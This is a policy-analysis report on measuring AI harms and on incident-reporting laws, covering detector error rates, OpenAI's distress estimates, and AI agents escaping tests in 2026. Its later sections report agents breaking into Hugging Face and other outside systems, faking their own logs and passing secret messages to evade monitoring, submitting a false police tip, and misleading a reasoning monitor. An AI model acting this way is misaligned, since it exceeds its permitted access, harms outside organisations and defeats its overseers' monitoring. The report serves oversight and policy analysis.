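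If the specificity is 99.8% instead, the same 5,000 flags give 0.003 / 0.798, or about 0.38%, which is nearly 3,800 real cases. Raising the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point increases the estimate by half. At 99.5%, the numerator would be zero, and every flag could be a false alarm.

Measuring specificity that precisely requires a test set of many thousands of harmless conversations. Out of only 1,000, the first detector would wrongly flag three on average and the second two, a difference that could easily be chance. The conversations should also resemble real traffic, because a detector that does well on polite English test questions may raise far more false alarms on slang, fiction or Portuguese.

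A headline rate of 0.5% could therefore stand for very different numbers of real cases. To let a reader work out what it means, an operator has to publish several things beside it:

- the definition of a case, and whether the rate counts messages, conversations or users
- the period, the number of conversations or users in the total, and the customers left out
- the flagged share before any correction
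- the detector's sensitivity and specificity, how many examples the operator tested them on, and who decided the right answers
- how often reviewers agreed about whether something was a case
- a range of uncertainty, and any change in the detector or definition since the last report

None of this would expose a conversation. It could help someone evade the detector, but overall error rates reveal much less than the detector's rules would.

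### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. They remain some of the most widely quoted figures that any AI operator has produced about harm among its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them for three categories:

| Category | What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
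|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | Users: explicit signs of possible planning or intent. Messages: explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures have different definitions, since the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure doesn't. Some users appear in more than one category, so adding the shares together would count some people more than once. "Emotional reliance" is the least precisely defined of the three categories. OpenAI tries to separate healthy use from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being, but a conversation log contains only what the user mentions about these parts of their life.

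OpenAI acknowledges that it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that small differences in method can greatly change the figures. It doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the shares for errors.

Detector errors matter a lot at such low rates. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% rate for suicidal planning to 900 million weekly users and got 1.35 million people a week. Suppose that 0.15% was the uncorrected flagged share and that the detector caught 80% of real cases. With a specificity of 99.9%, the true rate would be about 0.06%, or about 560,000 people. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would be about 0.18%, or nearly 1.6 million. For psychosis and mania, a specificity of 99.93% would be low enough for every flag to be false.

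False alarms distort a count of users more than a count of messages. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a person who sends 50 harmless messages a week has about a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. That is more than three times the published share for suicidal planning. An operator that counted a user after a single flag would need a very accurate detector or a second check.

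OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They weren't judging whether the user was psychotic, suicidal or dependent, so the figure doesn't measure agreement about that. Some agreement would also be expected by chance, since two people who each marked half the responses as undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time.

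In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real use, depending on the category. It doesn't give the rates before and after the update. A 65% cut could be a fall from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to 1.05%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad responses.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the prevalence estimates since, and NPR was still using them in August 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, which mainly covered time spent, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row. These figures don't measure distress, which can be serious even when a teenager uses ChatGPT for only ten minutes.

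OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, so the figure would be more informative alongside the share of similar conversations in which teenagers stop that quickly without a reminder.

On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published its own test of ChatGPT's teen version, using more than a dozen accounts. Alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none produced a timely alert. The test was too small to show how often alerts fail for real families, but OpenAI could measure that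 from its own records and publish how late the alerts arrive.

### What misuse reports count

When operators report on deliberate misuse, they usually describe cases without estimating how common it is. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists, and that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The Russian campaign used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of its claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

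These details are useful, particularly to an editor who has received an article from one of the seven journalists. They measure what the campaigns produced and, more roughly, how far it spread. They can't show how many readers changed their minds or how many other campaigns went undetected. If OpenAI reported twice as many campaigns next year, misuse might have doubled, or its investigators might have become better at finding it.

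A count of banned accounts would have similar problems. It wouldn't show how many people were involved, because one person can open fifty accounts and a whole propaganda office can share one. It would also include any users the operator banned by mistake. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers publish little about how they respond to rule-breaking or whether users can appeal. The number of successful appeals would give outsiders some idea of how many bans were wrong.

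A more informative misuse report would also state how much traffic the operator searched, the methods it used and the results of a random sample. Operators have a fair reason to withhold some of this, since people organising future campaigns will read the report too. As a compromise, when Anthropic shared Clio results with outside researchers, it disclosed most of the misuse it found and removed only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

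### Where self-monitoring stops

Many business customers don't appear in an operator's published figures. Tamkin and colleagues left Anthropic's business customers out of their published results, including everyone who uses Claude through its API, the connection for other companies' software. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but organisations with zero-retention agreements can be exempt. Businesses and people at home use these models for different work, so an analyst can't apply a rate from consumer conversations to a bank's loan assistant.

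A bank could measure its own assistant, but the developer won't learn the results unless the bank shares them. The bank may also miss some of its employees' AI use, since they sometimes take work questions to a chatbot on a personal account, which their employer can't see. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there may be no log.

Even a complete log may become less useful as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

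The operator also can't see what happens to a user after a conversation ends. NPR reported the story of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, in conversations that filled nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist didn't know how serious her condition was. Her mother learned about the chatbot months after her death, when the friend asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop. A detector might have found warning signs in those conversations, but an operator can't tell from a log whether a user who stops writing has recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

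## Deciding what must be reported, and by when

An operator that finds a problem through its own records has to work out whether a law covers the event and whether the event is severe enough to report. If it is, the operator also needs to know who should receive the report, when the deadline starts and what to write. Most events don't have to be reported, because no law covers them or they aren't severe enough.

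### Who has to report, and what counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places the reporting duty on a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition. A hospital or bank that only uses another firm's model has no such duty under any of the three laws.

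All three require developers to report a *critical safety incident*, which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes a death or injury
- a frontier model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour

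The laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime.

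Suppose Vanderbilt's assistant leaves a patient's chest pain out of a message and the patient dies. The hospital has no duty under these laws because it didn't train the model. OpenAI did, but it doesn't see the conversation. Even if the hospital told OpenAI, a model that summarises a message badly is probably not out of control, so OpenAI wouldn't have to report the death either. (Other laws on patient safety may still apply.)

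The European Union's AI Act has a broader trigger, the *serious incident*. It covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act uses this trigger for two duties. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, must report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A company that trained such a model and also sold a hiring tool built on it could have duties under both.

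| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
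| New York, RAISE Act (starts 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | Reports exempt; annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (starts 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | Reports exempt; annual summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
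| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Providers | Serious incident | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Providers | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

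Of these rules, only California's and the EU's rule for general-purpose models fully apply in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its law in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Many of the Illinois law's duties begin only in 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no delayed start date for incident reports.

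The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those for hiring tools and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. So for now, the EU's reporting rules apply mainly to the companies that make the largest models, even though harm from a hiring tool may be much harder to notice.

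The American fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the three laws if they fail to.

### When the clock starts

Suppose an engineer notices strange network traffic on 1 March 2027. By noon on 5 March, investigators have enough evidence to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on 12 March they confirm it. In Illinois, the developer must report by noon on 8 March. In California, the deadline is 20 March if "discovering" the incident means reasonably believing it occurred, or 27 March if it means confirming it.

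New York's text is harder to apply. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from the moment the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. It doesn't specify which applies if the dates differ. A cautious developer would use the earlier date, but one that wanted more time could argue for the later date.

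All these deadlines start only when the operator discovers the event. The time from an event to its discovery is the *detection lag*, and the time from discovery to telling an authority or the affected party is the *notification lag*. The laws limit only the notification lag. A developer that took six months to notice an incident and then reported it within two days would have met the deadline in every state.

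The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for that vague phrase. Companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

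The five-day category matters because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. If a signatory's agent breaks into another company's computers, the signatory can classify the break-in under the Code without first showing serious harm to property.

### What goes into the report

California's reporting form must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require a field for when the developer discovered the incident, so an official may be unable to tell from the form how long detection took or whether the report arrived on time. It also doesn't require fields for the model version, the number of people affected or the cause. A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

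The Code of Practice calls for much more: the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. An initial report can leave gaps, since a company rarely knows the root cause after two days.

The American reports stay mostly secret. California exempts them from its public records law because they could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, though the reporting threshold is so high that the summary may contain little. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether companies obey the law. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying,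 according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Members of the public can also file reports. California's officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### The federal definitions

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while AI agents are being trained or tested. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for it. National Law Review explains the agencies' two new definitions.

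A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the operator's means of human oversight. A *near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires anyone to be hurt. The agencies' examples include an agent that contacts outsiders or makes a payment without permission, or moves physical machinery in an unauthorised way.

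An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to do it. Suppose a purchasing agent sends $5,000 of the operator's money to a stranger. If the agent was following an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page, the payment falls outside the definition. The same loss could be a control incident if the agent made the payment on its own because it expected this to speed up a delivery.

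The agencies exclude cases in which an agent followed an attacker's instructions, to separate control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. An operator whose agent obeyed a malicious web page needs better defences against hostile text, but an operator whose agent broke its limits unprompted may need to change how it trains the model. Counting the two together would also make it harder to see whether agents were becoming more or less likely to leave their assigned tasks.

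The exclusion makes the count harder to produce, because an operator can't classify an event until it knows where the instruction came from. To find out, it needs a record of everything the agent read. It's also unclear how the definition treats an agent that follows a message from another of the operator's own agents. An overseer who wants to know how often agents cause harm would have to add the excluded attacks back in.

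Under the practices, operators should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target. After making any legally required reports, operators should also voluntarily share information about incidents and near misses with offices at NIST and the NSA. This resembles what the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls information sharing, which can be informal and continuous, unlike formal incident reporting.

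### A federal demand without a clear channel

The White House has taken a stricter position than its agencies. In October 2026, its AI task force said that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty and was not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the statement from Axios, adds that it was unclear how the task force would check compliance or punish failures.

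By mid-November the task force was relying more on encouragement. It urged federal agencies to limit for 12 months companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents so that they would report more, according to Bloomberg's account in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Emil Michael, the task force's deputy head, was still working with companies on reporting protocols. The next milestones came on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an external auditor, board reviews and internal controls among them, but no reporting channel.

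In December 2026, then, a White House statement tells American developers to report, while a set of federal practices describes reporting to NIST and the NSA as voluntary. A developer that wants to comply can report to both, but it would have trouble knowing how severe an event must be to require a report, or when the report is due. The public may learn little from such reports in any case. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models.

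A federal reporting rule could also simplify compliance with the state rules. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that is roughly as strict or stricter, once the state has designated that rule.

### Hugging Face under each rule

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the test's answers. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In Mission Local's account, neither Snow nor the office's spokesperson names the part of the definition that the event didn't meet. The spokesperson said only that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

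Three parts of the definition are fairly easy to rule out. The clauses on loss of control and stolen weights both require a death or injury, and none has been reported, although the agents did evade OpenAI's control. The third part covers catastrophic risks that have come true, but nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion.

The clause on deception comes much closer to covering this incident. The research non-profit METR found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get round OpenAI's monitoring. The incident began in an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. If the test wasn't meant to bring out deception of OpenAI, the exclusion shouldn't apply, although Mission Local describes the law as covering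 incidents outside an evaluation.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". California may have decided that breaking into one company did not demonstrate this. Somebody else could reasonably conclude that agents able to hide their activity and attack an outside company had made a billion-dollar attack more likely. The law leaves the first judgement to the developer, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

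The New York and Illinois laws would not have settled this, because they use the same definition. Their deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that must be reported. Under the October federal practices, the break-in would clearly be a control incident, assuming nobody instructed the agents to do it, but those practices are voluntary and came out three months later.

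Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the event was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, and that the companies would send more information (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). It is unclear from these remarks whether OpenAI had filed a formal incident report or only briefed the officials.

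In September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German wiki, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A spokesman wouldn't say when the report arrived. That month the Commission also told Euractiv that it knew about another OpenAI incident, called RubyGems, and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

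OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office later judged the documents insufficient. It sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such testing because it exempts research, but this is disputed (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

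### The case for reporting near misses and internal incidents

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published its proposals in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the firms their agents had breached. Several places already had mandatory reporting laws, so GovAI concludes that the laws have important gaps. It recommends that they cover near misses, and also incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. (It also wants independent investigations and protection for companies that report early.)

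The argument for reporting near misses is that luck often decides how much harm a failure does. Suppose an agent escapes a test, finds a hospital's password and tries to log in, but the password expired the day before. The operator's controls are as faulty as if the login had worked, and the operator can fix them before anyone is hurt. SB 53 and the EU's definition would probably not require a report, because no serious harm followed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, includes near misses in its working definition of an incident for a similar reason.

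SB 53 applies to internal models, and its form includes questions about them. If an unreleased model escaped and killed someone, the developer would have to report it. But a model partway through training may not yet have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model, and the exclusion covers some deception during tests. The high threshold for harm also matters more for internal models, because developers often find their failures before anyone outside is hurt.

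In August 2026, OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face break-in, and the word "could" might bring in some failed attempts. It wouldn't obviously cover an agent that made unauthorised payments or one that deceived only its own developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

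A broad reporting duty could take up a lot of staff time. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 an agent tries something forbidden and a safeguard stops it. The developer would have 100 possible near misses to report each day, or 36,500 a year. If each report took two hours to write, it would need about 35 full-time staff to write them. An official who spent 15 minutes on each report would need 25 hours to get through one day's reports from one company, and the serious ones would be easy to overlook. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the important early choices California has to make.

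Near-miss reports could also be dangerous if they leaked. A useful one may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed, or explain how an agent avoided detection. Sending it to several states, the US federal government and the EU would create more places to steal it from. But if every authority keeps the details secret, other developers can't use them to fix the same weakness. Officials could share the lesson first and hold back the technical details until the affected companies have made repairs.

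These burdens are a good reason not to require a report of every blocked command, but they don't justify a threshold that would exclude the Hugging Face break-in. A workable rule could require a prompt individual report whenever an agent gets past a control and reaches, or tries to enter, a system outside the company. Developers could report monthly totals of the attempts their safeguards stopped, alongside the number of agent tasks. An official could manage ten individual reports a year, and the totals could show whether agents were trying to get past safeguards more often.

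### Why diffuse harms rarely qualify

Even a near-miss rule applies only to events that happen at a particular time. The state reporting forms have a field for the date of the incident, which a developer could fill in for a break-in but not for a student's gradual loss of arithmetic skills. Similarly, job losses may cost people far more than $1 billion in wages, but no single incident causes them, and replacing clerks isn't a kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk covers.

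The words "single incident" would be hard to apply even where one company's model did the damage. Suppose a popular coding tool puts the same security flaw into the software of 10,000 businesses, and criminals use the flaw to steal $200,000 from each. The thefts would total $2 billion, but officials would have to decide whether they count as one incident. They might not need to, because writing insecure code isn't expert help with a weapon, an unsupervised crime by the model or an escape from control.

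The EU's definition comes closer because it includes indirect harm and breaches of fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women could meet it, but somebody must first find the pattern of rejections, and a vendor that doesn't know the applicants' sex can't find it alone. The Act also sets a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", which can involve people in several countries. That category requires an unlawful act, so it wouldn't cover millions of accurate, legal chatbot answers that together made voters' opinions more alike.

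Emotional reliance among ChatGPT's users, which OpenAI has estimated, could affect more than a million people, but it involves no event that would trigger a 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline. OpenAI published its estimate voluntarily, and none of the three state laws requires it to publish another.

A factory regulated under the Clean Water Act must regularly report its discharge figures, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The American AI laws have only a limited equivalent. If large frontier developers assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, they must send summaries of those assessments to the states. In California, they must normally do this every three months. The summaries don't have to cover how many customers received bad medical advice, became dependent on a chatbot or lost money to a scam written with the help of the developer's model.

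## How long operators took to find and disclose incidents in 2026

The reporting laws don't limit how long an operator can take to detect an incident, but in 2026 AI companies and the organisations their models had affected published enough dates to calculate this lag for several incidents. Nearly all of these arose while a company was training or testing a model, not while customers were using it.

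### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page. The model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

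The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police department's statement, which supplies most of the dates:

- 18 July: the model submits the tip
- 28 September: Anthropic discovers it and stops the test
- 7 October: Anthropic tells the police
- 8 October: the company and the police meet
- 9 October: Anthropic publishes its report, and the police issue their statement

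The detection lag was 72 days (13 in July, 31 in August and 28 in September). The notification lag added nine days, for a total of 81.

If a law had required Anthropic to report the tip within 15 days of discovering it, the deadline would have been 13 October. Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare, despite having taken 72 days to find the tip. (The American state laws would not have covered the tip, since nobody was hurt.) Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline, which would have expired on 1 October, but reporting on that day would have shortened the police's wait only from 81 days to 75.

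The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" Claude's false murder tip unacceptable, although the delay was closer to two months and three weeks. They could in principle have found the tip themselves, but they had no reason to look until Anthropic told them about it. They then located it in the website's records, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*. Anthropic found the tip because it had been reviewing its past test transcripts since July, as Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* explains.

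### Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI took much less time to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face helped it do so. OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July in its technical report. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was affected.

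On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about agent activity inside OpenAI's systems. Staff who followed it up found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating. By the end of 20 July, both companies knew they were probably investigating the same event, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

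Counted from 11 July, the detection lag was nine days and the notification lag was less than one day. But OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble as early as late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network during a test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service. They took the service offline and repaired it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

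OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Somebody at OpenAI therefore had part of the evidence about eight weeks before the company understood it. The May signs came before the break-in, so acting on them might have prevented it.

This makes "discovery" hard to date. If it means the first time an employee sees something odd, almost any large company will be found to have discovered the incident early. If it means when senior staff understand the event, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report it. An overseer would learn more from the dates of every related alert, and what staff decided each time, than from a single discovery date.

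### Searching old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

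For this first search, Anthropic used AI agents to go through 141,006 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each test run. It picked runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set of others that also had internet access. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, the non-profit reviewing the incidents, and found a fourth break-in. It had happened in January, so Anthropic took between six and eight months to discover it.

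Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), and picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity."

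The search could still have missed incidents because Claude did not review the other 472 million or so transcripts in the second stage. Web addresses are also a poor warning sign in a test where the model is supposed to use the web, as in Philadelphia, because nearly every transcript contains them. The reviewer has to recognise that pressing "submit" on a particular form was wrong.

The reviewer can also be misled. Anthropic separately tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as harmless. The search of 481 million transcripts found this incident, but Anthropic already knew about it.

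Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that a search would find unknown ones. If each catch were independent, a search that caught half of such incidents would find all four about once in 16 attempts. Anthropic had also studied the four before it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

The words "similar or worse" also did not rule out less serious incidents, and Anthropic's October report described several. In one, according to Clubic, a Claude model doing a scientific analysis ran commands on a university's server without permission. OpenAI's review was even larger, covering "billions" of training and test runs. It had made its monitoring tools better at recognising the kinds of behaviour it saw in the Hugging Face incident. This should help it find repeats, but the tools may miss an agent that causes harm in a new way.

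Fast searches can also lead to wrong explanations. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). This explanation relied heavily on the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. The dates and the number of victims in the first report were more accurate than the explanation.

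### Questions about network logs

Besides transcripts, operators can check network logs, which list the connections a machine makes regardless of what the model writes about them. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, a single successful connection to an outside address shows that something is wrong. Software can raise the alarm within seconds, without anyone having to judge whether the model meant harm.

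On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had been monitoring the models during the incidents. They also asked why Irregular had not detected them, what logging and monitoring Irregular had in place, and whether Anthropic believed it had now found every unauthorised action. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether the companies had collected network logs from the test environments, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing those logs.

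According to Casar, Anthropic's August reply did not answer the question about earlier warning signs. It also did not include the number of times in the past year that a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September.

Anthropic acknowledged in its July report that it and Irregular could have reviewed "evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly", and that watching the test logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. This suggests that at least some network logs existed. If so, Anthropic or Irregular may have had evidence of the April break-in for about three months without anyone reading it. Casar pointed out in the letter that nothing in the August reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

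### Eighty-three days to tell Canberra

While reviewing old runs, OpenAI found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending during an internal test, and the agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

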